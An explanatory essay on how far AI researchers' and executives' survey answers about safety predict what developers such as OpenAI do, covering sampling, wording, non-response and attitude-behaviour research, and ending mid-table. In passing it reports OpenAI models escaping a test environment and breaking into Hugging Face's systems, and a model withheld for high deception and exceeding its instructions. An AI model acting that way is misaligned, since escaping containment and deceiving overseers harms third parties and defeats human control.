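# Do Stated Safety Priorities in Surveys Predict What AI Developers Do?

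## What is being predicted, and from what

Surveys of people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) often ask whether the field, or the companies in it, should put more weight on safety, meaning keeping AI systems reliable and under human control. Large majorities tend to say yes. Such an answer is a *stated priority*, which is something a person or company says should matter, or matter more, in answer to a question or in a public statement. Journalists and forecasters sometimes treat stated priorities as evidence of what AI companies will do next. The strength of that evidence depends on the *say-do gap*, the difference between what a person or company says it values or will do and what it then does.

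*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, by Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, reports an autumn 2019 survey of 524 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Of these, 68% wanted safety prioritised more than it was. Two later decisions by OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, are examples of what such a survey might predict. In early 2026 OpenAI disbanded a seven-person team whose job was to promote its mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. That summer it held back parts of the development and release of a model called Astra while it strengthened the protections around the model, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

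These two decisions give the survey one miss and one hit, but neither is strong evidence. The team promoted a mission rather than testing safety. The delay came shortly after OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, which gave managers a reason to slow down regardless of what conference authors had thought in 2019. Most of the people who answered the survey also did not make either decision.

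### Who answers

Academic researchers are probably the easiest group to reach, since their names and addresses are on their papers. They know the technology and train the people companies hire, but they have no say in product launches. A sample from conference papers also includes industry scientists, but respondents to Zhang and colleagues' survey were more likely than non-respondents to work in academia.

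Staff of *frontier developers*, the companies that build the most capable general AI models, see decisions from the inside. They can argue, delay work or leave, but they usually cannot overrule anyone. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust", and the three accused the company of putting corporate interests ahead of safety (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). A poll of safety staff that month would have been a poor guide to their managers' views.

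Executives of companies that build AI are closest to the decision, but they also have the most to gain from sounding responsible. Sometimes a company responds as a whole. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, sends developers a questionnaire for its AI Safety Index, which grades them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reported that five of the nine companies in one round completed it.

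Executives of companies that only use AI, such as banks or hospital chains, far outnumber executives of developers, so a headline about "business leaders" and AI safety is usually about them. They may well be thinking of customer data, or of a chatbot that gives wrong advice. They can slowly influence a frontier developer through what they buy, but that gives them no say over whether or when it releases a given model.

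On some questions, survey results depend on which group was asked. Tech Brew (2025) reported on a survey in which 25% of people working in the AI industry, compared with 20% of the British public, would let AI companies train their models on any publicly available data. Academics who study AI sided with the public and were even more likely to want creators' explicit permission to be required. Yet Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between academic and industry researchers on how much of their work researchers should share. One possible explanation is that the groups differ when a question directly affects the employer's business, but two questions are weak evidence for this.

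### Who decides at a developer

OpenAI is a convenient case because it has published who makes its decisions. Its *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, is a *safety framework*, a developer's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. Under it, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or a designee, makes the final decision on release and may accept any remaining risk. Leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". The board may reverse the decision.

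The board's formal role has grown since then. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured 20 concessions from it, which Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign coalition critical of the restructuring, has tracked. The nonprofit that oversees the company has a Safety and Security Committee that can halt a release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had formally requested a delay twice and that its requests for information had caused delays on many other occasions. It is unclear how independent the committee can be. Kolter is the only director who sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has its own staff for this oversight.

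Investors have no formal role in release decisions at OpenAI. The concessions require directors to disregard stockholders' financial interests when they decide on safety and security, but OpenAI has not said publicly which decisions this covers. It presumably covers a model release. It might not cover the size of a safety team, in which case directors could consider stockholders' interests when they set it. Investors also fund the company, which is reportedly planning to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner.

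Research leads and their teams sit below all of these and make choices that may never reach a board. On 27 June 2026, weeks before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's responders linked some suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test and advised that stopping the test "was not required". A survey of chief executives would not have picked up the attitudes behind that decision. Other developers divide these powers differently, so a forecaster has to work out whose opinion a given decision depends on at each company.

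### Attitudes, intentions, commitments and behaviour

People's statements about safety differ in how much they bind the speaker. An *attitude* is a view of what is good, and the 68% figure measures one. Zhang and colleagues asked, "How much should AI safety be prioritized relative to today?" The question doesn't specify who would have to do the prioritising, and answering it commits the respondent to nothing. A respondent who says "more" thinks that safety gets too little priority now, so a large majority for "more" is at least as much a sign of a shortfall as of coming change.

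An *intention* is a plan for one's own conduct. In the same survey, 31% said that they would resign, or threaten to, if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human operator. More respondents, 58%, strongly opposed other researchers working on such weapons, but that is a view about what is right, not a plan to act on it. The 31% also includes both people who would resign and people who would only threaten to.

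A *commitment* is a public promise that others can check. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to meet Californian and European legal requirements, OpenAI promises to publish the changes, with reasons, within 30 days of any material update to the document. Outsiders can check whether it meets that deadline. OpenAI also writes in the document that it "may solicit and obtain input" from outside experts. Although this line appears among the commitments, it is not one, because OpenAI could not break it whether or not it sought any input.

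*Observable behaviour* is conduct that an outsider can date and count, such as staff assigned, teams closed, models delayed and tests published. OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and restarted one large training run on 28 August 2026. A forecast can be checked against those dates, but outsiders have only the company's word for them, since they cannot watch a training run. Release delays leave more public evidence. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), for instance, came out on 7 August, more than three weeks before OpenAI's own longer account.

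It is often hard to tell whether a company has closed a team. The Financial Times reported that at the end of July 2026 OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) sets out both accounts, which agree that senior staff within existing teams now hold responsibility for areas such as biology and cybersecurity, but disagree on whether that amounts to disbanding. A forecast that "OpenAI will close a safety team in 2026" would need to define "close" in advance for people to agree on whether it came true.

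### Four things "predict" can mean

A claim that survey answers predict behaviour can be about the *level* of a behaviour, such as the share of a company's researchers who will work on safety next year; the *ranking* of companies by that share; the *direction of change*, meaning whether the share will rise or fall; or the *probability of a single event*, such as the delay of a particular model. Survey answers can predict one of these well and the others badly.

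It is easy to confuse a developer's rank with its level of performance. In the AI Safety Index, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ranked first with a C+, ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which each received a C. The ranking supports the claim that Anthropic did best, but a C+ hardly supports the claim that it did well.

Suppose surveyors ask research managers at four companies what percentage of research staff *should* work on safety, while an auditor counts the percentage who *do*. A year later, they repeat the survey and the count.

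| Company | Should, year 1 | Do, year 1 | Should, year 2 | Do, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 12% | 45% | 11% |
| B | 30% | 8% | 35% | 7% |
| C | 20% | 5% | 25% | 4% |
| D | 10% | 3% | 15% | 2% |
| Average | 25% | 7% | 30% | 6% |

The survey ranks the four companies in the correct order in both years, but the managers' answers are far too high. In the first year they average 25%, while the auditor finds an average of 7%. Each company's answer is between 3.3 and 4 times the auditor's figure.

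A forecaster who has seen the auditor's first count can correct some of this by multiplying each answer by 7/25, the ratio of the two averages. The first-year estimates then become 11.2%, 8.4%, 5.6% and 2.8%, all within a point of the real figures. In the second year, the managers asked for more safety work, so the same correction raises the estimated average from 7% to 8.4%, but the companies' actual average fell to 6%.

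Let *s* be the stated figure and *b* the behaviour, and suppose that some rule *f* relates them, so that *b* = *f*(*s*). The stated figures give the correct ranking as long as *f* rises with *s*. Predicting the level correctly requires knowing *f*, which is only possible if somebody has measured the behaviour. Predicting the direction of change from a change in the answers also requires *f* to stay roughly the same from one year to the next, which it does not do in the table.

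Changes in survey results over time can also be hard to interpret because the question may change. The share of machine-learning researchers who wanted safety prioritised more rose from 49% in a 2016 survey to 68% in a similar survey in 2019. Zhang and colleagues had updated the definition of AI safety in between, and they acknowledge that the new wording may account for the difference. We would need to establish that opinion shifted before asking whether companies followed.

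Predicting a single event is different again, because the outcome can depend on more than stated priorities. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been planned for October, because the model had fallen short on safety. Four weeks earlier, the company had judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release. Anyone's stated priorities are unlikely to have changed much in that time. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, pointed to the model's conduct, saying that it showed high levels of deception and went beyond what it had been asked to do.

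A survey answer should change the forecast for an event like that only if companies that will go ahead answer differently from companies that won't. If executives at every developer say that safety deserves more weight, a forecaster has no reason to change the forecast. A single outcome is also little help in judging a forecast. What happened in September didn't prove that someone who had given a cancellation a 10% chance was wrong. Testing that person's forecasts would take many of them, enough to see whether events given a 10% chance happen about a tenth of the time.

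### The order of work

A sensible way to interpret a survey result is to start with who answered and what exactly they were asked, then consider whether the answer could bear on the company's decision, given who makes that decision. If it could, research on corporate promises in other industries supplies a *base rate*, which is how often an event of a given kind has happened in comparable past cases.

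The AI companies' record comes after the base rate because that record is short and its cases are vivid. A forecaster who starts with a cancelled model or a fired researcher will find it hard to give enough weight to the duller figures from other industries. The section on the companies' record starts with safety staffing and team closures, then covers releases, delays and pauses. Written pledges come next, since they are more specific than survey answers and so easier to compare with what a company did, and the calculation comes last.

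## Reading the surveys: who answered and what they were asked

Surveys of AI researchers seem to differ on how much safety worries them. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, has asked conference authors several times since 2016 how much society should prioritise AI safety research. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, October 2025) reports that 49% wanted it prioritised more in 2016, 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. The 68% that Zhang and colleagues found in 2019 fits well with these figures. But in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked researchers what one thing most worried them about AI, and only 3% named existential risk, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe.

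Two smaller surveys add to the confusion because both produced a figure of 77%, but for different questions. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. Of these, 77% put designing systems with an "acceptable risk-benefit profile" ahead of directly pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

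| Survey | When | Answers | Response rate | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2016 wave | 2016 | 167 on this question | above 15% | How much should society prioritise AI safety research, compared with now? | 49% more |
| Zhang and colleagues | Sept–Oct 2019 | 524 | 17% | How much should AI safety be prioritised, compared with today? | 68% more |
| AI Impacts, 2022 wave | June–Aug 2022 | 738, of whom 263 on this question | 17% | As in 2016 | 68% more |
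| AI Impacts, 2023 wave | Oct 2023 | 2,778, of whom 1,329 on this question | 15% | As in 2016 | 70% more |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 4,260 | 7.6% | What one thing most worries you about AI? | 3% existential risk |
| AAAI members | Published 2025 | 475 | – | Acceptable risk-benefit profile, or direct pursuit of AGI? | 77% risk-benefit profile |
| Field | Published 2025 | 111 | 10% | Should technical researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? | 77% agree |

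Other write-ups give slightly different numbers. AI Impacts first reported the 2022 result as 69%, and an early version of Zhang and colleagues' paper gives 47% for 2016. Neither difference matters for a forecast. AI Impacts also ran a wave in 2024. In autumn 2025, Katja Grace, who leads the series, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods that those results were "coming soon", but the 2023 wave still appears to be the latest published.

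### What counted as safety

Not all the surveys defined safety the same way. Zhang and colleagues gave respondents a broad definition of safety work as work that makes AI more robust, easier to trust and more likely to do what its operator wants. By this definition, a company improves safety when it gets its chatbot to follow instructions more reliably. That also improves the product, so the company would probably do it whether or not it prioritized safety.

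AI Impacts defined safety research differently. Its definition covers research "primarily aimed at minimizing potential risks of AI systems" and excludes any safety that is a by-product of making systems more capable, so much of the chatbot company's work would not count. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) lists the examples respondents saw, which include making the workings of models easier for humans to interpret, formal verification (proving mathematically that a program behaves as specified) and research on long-term existential risks. They also include policy research on how to maximise the public benefits of AI, a very different goal from preventing extinction. In 2023 half the respondents saw a further example about bias in AI models, and adding it made no difference to the results.

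Two people could therefore both answer "much more" in 2023, one thinking about human extinction and the other about software that discriminates against job applicants. Their employer could address one of these concerns and do nothing about the other.

AI Impacts asked what *society* should prioritise. Someone who wants governments to fund more university research on safety would answer "more", but might have no view on what OpenAI or Google should do. Zhang and colleagues' question names no actor, so answers to it may not reflect views about AI developers either.

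Neither question included a trade-off, either. Respondents could ask for more safety research without saying what should get less money or attention. Another part of the 2023 AI Impacts survey shows how much this can matter. Respondents read an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a highly capable AI may give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. Of those who answered, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But only 31% said it was more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI, and 30% said it was less valuable.

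Respondents also chose which rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose slower progress and 38% chose faster. Wanting more safety research is different from wanting companies to slow down, so a forecaster should not use the 70% figure to predict delayed releases. The 35% is not a direct guide to delays either, because respondents were told to assume that a change of speed would affect all projects equally, and someone who would support slowing the whole field might object to slowing only their own employer.

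In the AAAI survey, 76% also thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. Members who doubt that AGI is within reach have a reason unrelated to danger for not pursuing it directly. The 77% therefore probably includes both cautious and sceptical members, and the two groups might react very differently if AGI began to look achievable.

Field's survey shows how easily people agree with a statement about concern. While 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. The percentages add up to 120%, so if everyone rated both statements, at least 20% agreed with both. People can worry about a risk and still think that others exaggerate it. A headline giving only the first figure would make the group sound more alarmed than it was.

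### Can 3% and 70% both be right?

O'Donovan and colleagues' question about the single greatest worry measures something narrower than the priority questions do. A researcher who worries about both deepfakes and extinction has to pick one, and the other isn't counted. The most common worry, malicious use, came up in only 10.6% of answers, followed by misuse at 9.9% and misinformation at 8.8%.

The 3% also depends on how the researchers sorted the answers. They read 3,718 of them and assigned each to as many as three of 51 categories. "Existential risk" accounted for 3.4%. Alignment and control (4.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment, which covers the loss of human agency or meaning (1.0%), were separate categories. All four add up to at most 10%, or somewhat less if some answers fell into more than one category. That would put the broader group of worries about level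 with malicious use. Both the 3% and the broader total are reasonable summaries of the same answers.

The AI Impacts respondents ranked their concerns similarly. When asked about eleven scenarios for the next thirty years, 86% said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other scenario. Yet between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Many researchers seem to regard extinction as a real possibility but worry more about misinformation.

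For a forecaster, this means "safety" in a survey headline may refer to work that a company does not classify as safety. If most respondents have misinformation and misuse in mind, a company that adds filters against deepfakes has done some of what they want, even if it has hired no one to study extinction risk.

### Has opinion shifted?

The rise from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2019 was probably real and not a result of the changed definition, because AI Impacts went back to its 2016 definition in 2022 and also found 68%.

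Chance can't easily explain the difference. If *p* is the share giving an answer and *n* is the number of people who answered, the usual margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

The margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way for the 167 people who answered in 2016, and about 6 points for the 263 who answered in 2022. The 19-point rise between those surveys is too large to be explained by chance in who answered. The further rise to 70% in 2023 is well within the margin, so it gives no reason to think opinion changed.

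It is less clear whether individual researchers changed their minds. The 2016 survey covered people who had published at two large conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2015, and the 2022 survey covered people who had published there in 2021. Many of the 2021 group were probably students or in other fields in 2015. Newcomers with different views would raise the percentage even if nobody who answered in 2016 had changed their mind. This matters if the people who run AI companies today mostly belong to the 2015 group.

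In the 2022 survey, respondents collectively gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. In the 2023 survey, conducted after ChatGPT came out, that date moved up to 2047. Support for prioritising safety research hardly changed between the two surveys. A forecaster who sees researchers expect faster progress in AI should not assume that their priorities have changed too.

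### The people who did not answer

More than four in five of the researchers whom AI Impacts and Zhang and colleagues contacted did not reply. Suppose that a share *r* of the people contacted respond, that *p* of the respondents want safety prioritised more, and that *q* of the non-respondents do. The share among everyone contacted is then

*rp* + (1 − *r*)*q*.

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the response rate *r* was 0.15, and the share of respondents who wanted more priority for safety, *p*, was 0.70. If *q* is the share among non-respondents, the share among everyone invited was 0.105 + 0.85*q*. That is 10.5% if no non-respondent wanted more priority for safety and 95.5% if all of them did. Those extremes are absurd, but they show how little the response rate alone narrows the range of possible true figures.

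The majority would disappear only if *q* among non-respondents were below about 46%, which is 24 points lower than among respondents. A gap that size is large but possible. Zhang and colleagues' figures give nearly the same threshold.

AI Impacts took several steps to prevent a gap like this. Its invitation described the topic vaguely, as the future of AI progress, so that people who worry about AI risk would have no special reason to open it. It also offered $50 to about 1,000 people and nothing to about 1,000 others. The group offered money responded at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts extended the payment to everyone. Of the people who answered any questions, 95% finished the survey, which suggests that few quit in irritation at the questions about extinction.

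People strongly worried about AI do not seem to have dominated the sample. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had taken a particular interest in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Grace also looked separately at people who had thought little or very little about the subject, and their median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole group. This is good evidence that worried respondents did not skew the extinction estimate, but weaker evidence about the 70%, because people who had rarely thought about AI risk could still differ from the rest on how much research it deserves.

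The surveys probably under-represent senior people. AI Impacts found that authors with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average person it contacted. Zhang and colleagues' respondents also had lower h-indexes, a measure of how much a researcher publishes and how often others cite it, than the people who did not respond. Senior researchers are presumably more likely to lead teams and influence executives. In the AI Impacts survey, seniority made little difference to the answers, at least on extinction risk.

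Response rates are hard to compare because survey teams calculate them differently. O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 preprint authors (preprints are papers posted online before peer review). Their 7.6% response rate is based on the 7,595 people who started the survey. Only 5,318 finished, and the team analysed 4,260 of those, or 4.3% of the people emailed. AI Impacts' 15% includes anyone who answered at least one question, as a share of the email addresses that worked. Counting finished surveys as a share of all addresses emailed gives about 13% for AI Impacts and 5% for O'Donovan and colleagues, who offered no payment, which may account for part of the difference.

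Their sample was broader, however. It covered 92 countries and included social scientists who study AI and researchers in other sciences who use it, although 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations. It therefore represents people who work with AI in general better than those who build the most capable systems. When asked about training data, 47% of the academics and 43% of the industry researchers in this sample chose explicit permission from creators, which was not a significant difference. The contrast Tech Brew reported between the two groups may therefore be smaller than it looked.

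A label like "AI expert" can obscure how respondents were chosen. The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 "AI experts" in 2024. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) points out that they were all US residents who had published on AI, so the results can't represent Chinese developers, for example.

A small sample can come largely from one mailing list. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, but most of the safety researchers who replied had come through one fellowship programme in Cambridge. Safety researchers made up 9.3% of the 111 respondents, or about ten people. Their average agreement that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks was 4.71 out of 5, compared with 3.71 for the roughly eighteen respondents from industry. The direction of that difference is unsurprising, but its size could easily reflect what the fellowship looks for in applicants.

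### The argument over framing

O'Donovan and colleagues object to more than the sampling in the AI Impacts series. They argue that AI Impacts hides how uncertain and divided researchers are by treating them as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and asking them to put a number on human extinction. They also argue that such questions leave no room for respondents to think about risk in other terms, and they point out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk.

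Grace's *FAQ*, which O'Donovan and colleagues cite in their 2026 paper, already addresses much of this. She agrees that researchers' predictions are unreliable. In the 2023 survey, people asked to give a date for a stated probability expected machines to outperform humans at every task in about 17 years, while people asked to give a probability for a stated date expected it in about 34. The difference in wording should not have affected the answer. But Grace argues that governments and companies already act on guesses about the future, and that a large group of informed people probably guesses better than whoever is making the decision. The survey also disproves the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction, even if every individual estimate is poor.

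She in turn criticizes O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, an earlier report of which had appeared in 2025, for its low response rate, for reporting no efforts to measure non-response bias, and for excluding a fifth of the completed surveys. O'Donovan and colleagues write that they kept only completed surveys whose respondents had ticked a consent box, which may explain the exclusions. They also acknowledge that the people who chose to answer are unlikely to be perfectly representative.

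The objection to forecasting is a good reason to distrust precise probabilities of extinction. It is much weaker against the question about priorities, because respondents can say what they want without making a forecast. That question leaves out who should act and what they would have to give up, and these omissions are bigger problems than the choice to ask experts.

The concern about who runs the surveys is harder to dismiss, although nobody appears to have slanted the results. Zhang and colleagues' survey found almost the same percentage as the AI Impacts surveys, but it was not fully independent of them. Two of its authors, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, also worked on the 2016 survey in the AI Impacts series. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded work on existential risk from AI, helped pay for Zhang and colleagues' survey and for the later AI Impacts waves. Both teams also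 surveyed authors from the same two conferences. The agreement between their results still provides some support for the figure, because the surveys used different definitions, but less than agreement between two unconnected surveys would.

Grace argues that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so there is little to gain from pleasing a funder. She adds that it would be odd to spend about $100,000 paying respondents to reduce bias and then introduce bias on purpose. That seems right about deliberate distortion. But funders can also influence a survey by supporting people who find certain questions interesting, and paying respondents doesn't prevent that.

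### Surveys of executives

Large surveys of executives mostly reach companies that use AI rather than build it. For example, MIT Sloan Management Review and the Boston Consulting Group have surveyed managers across many industries about "responsible AI", the usual business term for policies meant to keep a company's use of AI fair, reliable and lawful. Grace and colleagues refer readers to a 2023 McKinsey survey for the views of corporate leaders.

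A random survey of executives at large companies can include few AI developers or none. The Future of Life Institute approached nine AI developers in one round of its AI Safety Index. Suppose a survey firm has a list of 10,000 large companies that includes all nine, picks 1,000 companies at random and interviews one executive at each. On average, it would interview 0.9 executives from the nine developers, and the chance of missing all nine is 0.9⁹, or about 39%. Even if it reached all nine, changing all their answers would move the headline percentage by at most 0.9 percentage points.

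A breakdown by industry doesn't isolate frontier developers, because the "technology" category in a business survey includes software firms, consultancies and phone makers, most of which buy their models from someone else. Unless a survey reports how many respondents work at frontier developers, it is safest to assume that almost none do.

These surveys may still help with other forecasts. If a growing share of corporate buyers say they demand safety tests from their suppliers, developers have a commercial reason to publish more tests. This forecast assumes that buyers will do what they say and that developers will respond, and either assumption could be wrong. Buyers' demands might also do nothing for research on catastrophic risks.

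Respondents' seniority can also be unclear. "Executive" may mean anyone from the head of a regional sales office to a chief executive, and only a handful of people at a frontier developer can stop a release. A forecaster would learn from a survey of 50 managers at such a company about the environment in which those few people work, which is useful but indirect evidence of what they would do.

### Anthropic's survey of its staff

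Anthropic, a frontier developer, has surveyed its own employees. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares their answers with those of the American public. According to a summary on PyTorchKR (2026), a Korean forum for machine-learning developers, the sample was 1,334 staff and 10,980 US adults, surveyed in August 2026.

The staff expect AI to advance much further by 2030 than the public does. By then, 91% of the staff and 39% of the public expect AI to be able to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, think AI could by then do at least four-fifths of their current work. Experience with AI may explain some of this difference. Among people in the public sample who use AI at work, 26% said that a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 59% of the staff.

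These questions measure expectations, not priorities, so the 91% doesn't show that respondents want strong precautions. Someone who expects Nobel-level AI by 2030 might want to slow down because the stakes are high, or speed up to cure diseases sooner or to get there before a less careful rival. Between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, forecasts moved by more than a decade and priorities by two points, which suggests that expectations and priorities are only weakly related.

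The staff survey is relevant to some forecasts. Employees who expect AI to take over most of their own work within four years may put more effort into automating research, including safety research. Forecasting how Anthropic will divide that effort would require a survey question on the subject, such as what share of the company's computing power should go to safety work.

Employees' answers to their employer's survey also call for more caution than answers to an outside survey. Staff may guess which results the company would like to publish, and they have more to lose if a manager can trace a reply. This is probably a minor worry for a question about Nobel-level discoveries, but it would be a serious one if Anthropic asked its staff whether the company was releasing models too quickly.

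### Company questionnaires and petitions

Companies, rather than individuals, answer the questionnaire that the Future of Life Institute sends to developers for its Index. A company's policy staff and lawyers probably check the answers before they go out, and the company has to stand by them in public. That makes the answers less candid than anonymous ones but more useful as commitments. If a company writes that it has a process for employees to report safety concerns, a journalist can ask employees whether it exists.

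Five of the nine companies completed the questionnaire in the round that Axios reported on. That 56% response rate is far higher than any researcher survey achieved, but with so few companies, the four missing ones could change the result a great deal. If all five respondents said they let outside testers examine their models before release, the true share among the nine could be anywhere from 56%, if none of the other four did so, to 100%. Describing the practice as universal among developers "that responded" would be accurate but would probably mislead most readers.

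A company's refusal to answer a survey is publicly visible, unlike a busy conference author's failure to respond. Anyone can see which companies declined and whether they decline again the following year. A refusal should lower a forecast of good conduct only modestly, because it could mean that the company has something to hide, that its lawyers dislike questionnaires, or that its managers object to the organisation that sent the survey.

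Petitions are a different kind of evidence because signers select themselves. By early April 2018 about 3,000 Google employees had signed a petition against Project Maven, the company's AI work for the US Department of Defense. That count is weak evidence of opinion at Google, which employed tens of thousands of people. Those who didn't sign may have supported the project, feared for their careers or never seen the petition. A survey of 3,000 randomly chosen employees would have measured staff opinion much better.

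The petition was probably a better predictor of what Google would do than a survey. The employees wanted Google to pull out, a specific step its managers could take, and signing carried some risk. Google then decided not to renew the contract, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the petition. A petition from employees also adds to the pressure inside a company, while a survey only records views that may or may not create pressure there. Hindsight may skew this comparison, since people remember Project Maven because the petition succeeded. A fair estimate of how often petitions work would have to include those that managers ignored, which are easier to forget.

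A petition's value depends as much on what it asks for as on how many people sign it. In May 2023 many prominent AI scientists signed a one-sentence statement saying, in part, that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The signatures show that leading people in the field were concerned about extinction. But the statement doesn't ask any particular company to do anything by any particular date, so a company can't fail to comply with it, and an executive can sign it without changing any plans.

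When a petition makes a specific request, it helps to calculate what share of each company's staff signed it. A hundred signatures from one company's research division might put direct pressure on that company, especially if some of the signatories would be hard to replace, whereas a thousand from universities would not.

### A checklist for any survey result

Readers can learn most of what matters about a new survey from six checks. These take a few minutes if the full questionnaire and a description of the methods are available, and a survey published without either deserves little weight.

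- Population: count the respondents who work at frontier developers, then those who could influence the decision in question. If the published results give only a broad category, such as "business leaders" or "AI experts", assume that there are few of either.

- Wording: copy out the full question, including any definition and examples. Note who is supposed to act, and whether respondents had to give anything up in order to choose the safer option.

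- Response rate: divide the number of completed surveys by the number of invitations, whatever rate the authors report. Then work out how different the non-respondents would have to be to reverse the result.

- Sponsor: find out who paid and who wrote the questions. If two surveys agree, check whether they share funders, authors or mailing lists before treating them as separate pieces of evidence.

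- Anonymity: ask whether an employer or the public could connect an answer to a person. Zhang and colleagues withheld individual answers because the pool of researchers was small enough for readers to identify some of them. Removing names may not be enough at a single company, where a job title and a length of service can identify someone.

- Date: use the date on which people answered, since publication can come much later. The 2023 AI Impacts survey took two years to appear in a journal, and O'Donovan and colleagues published in March 2026 what researchers had told them in the summer of 2024. Answers that old describe what people thought of earlier models, and some of the respondents will have changed jobs since.

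## Deciding whether an answer can predict a company's decision

A survey can pass every check on that list and still be useless for forecasting what a company will do, because the opinions it accurately measures may be unrelated to the company's conduct. Psychologists have spent about ninety years studying a simpler version of this problem, whether a person's opinions predict their own behaviour.

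### What psychologists found

In the early 1930s the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a young Chinese couple, at a time when prejudice against Asians was widespread. Only one of the 251 hotels and restaurants they visited turned them away. Six months later LaPiere wrote to these businesses to ask whether they would accept "members of the Chinese race as guests". Of the 128 that replied, 118 (92%) said no.

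Dockery and Bedeian (1989) argue in *Attitudes versus actions* that LaPiere was criticising questionnaires and warning researchers not to assume that a written answer captures how someone tends to act. Many later writers took his findings as proof that attitudes have little to do with behaviour, which Dockery and Bedeian consider a misreading.

Other early results were just as discouraging. In 1937 the psychologist Corey measured students' attitudes to cheating and then let them mark their own tests. He found virtually no correlation between their attitudes and whether they cheated. (A correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two things go together, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect one.) By the late 1960s there were at least 45 such studies, according to *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior* (Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues, 2021). Allan Wicker reviewed the literature in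 1969, concluded that the correlations were "rarely above .30, and often are near zero", and doubted that stable attitudes existed.

Later reviews found a stronger link between attitudes and behaviour. *Attitudes and the Prediction of Behavior* (Kraus, 1995) pooled 88 studies that measured attitudes before behaviour and found an average correlation of 0.38. This is higher than Wicker's figure partly because most of the studies Wicker reviewed used a broad attitude to predict one specific act, while the later reviews also included studies that asked people about the act itself.

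*Forming Attitudes That Predict Future Behavior* (Glasman and Albarracín, 2006) reports the highest of the well-known averages, 0.52. It covers 128 experimental conditions and 4,598 people, but nearly all the studies took place in laboratories with college students, who formed opinions about something new to them, such as a set of puzzles or a proposed university exam. The researchers measured behaviour immediately after the attitude in 44% of the conditions and waited at most two weeks in the rest. A forecaster predicting what a company will do next year should not expect a figure close to 0.52.

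Intentions generally predict behaviour somewhat better than attitudes do. *Implementation intentions* (Prestwich and colleagues, 2015) cites a summary of 422 studies in which intentions accounted for 28% of the variation in behaviour (a correlation of 0.53). But a correlation doesn't show that changing someone's intention would change what they do. Webb and Sheeran (2006) tested this in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, using 47 experiments that randomly assigned some people to a treatment that strengthened their intentions. On average, the treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36. If intentions rise between two surveys, behaviour will therefore probably change less, perhaps only half as much.

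### What a correlation is worth to a forecaster

If half of a large group favour an act, half oppose it, and half of the whole group do it, the correlation between attitude and action equals the difference between the proportions of supporters and opponents who act. An *r* of 0.38 then means that 69% of supporters act and 31% of opponents do, a difference of 38 percentage points.

For a forecast of an amount, such as a percentage of staff, the useful quantity is √(1 − *r*²), which is the forecaster's typical error with the survey divided by the typical error without it.

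| What the researchers correlated with behaviour | *r* | Share who act, if in favour | Share who act, if opposed | Reduction in typical error |
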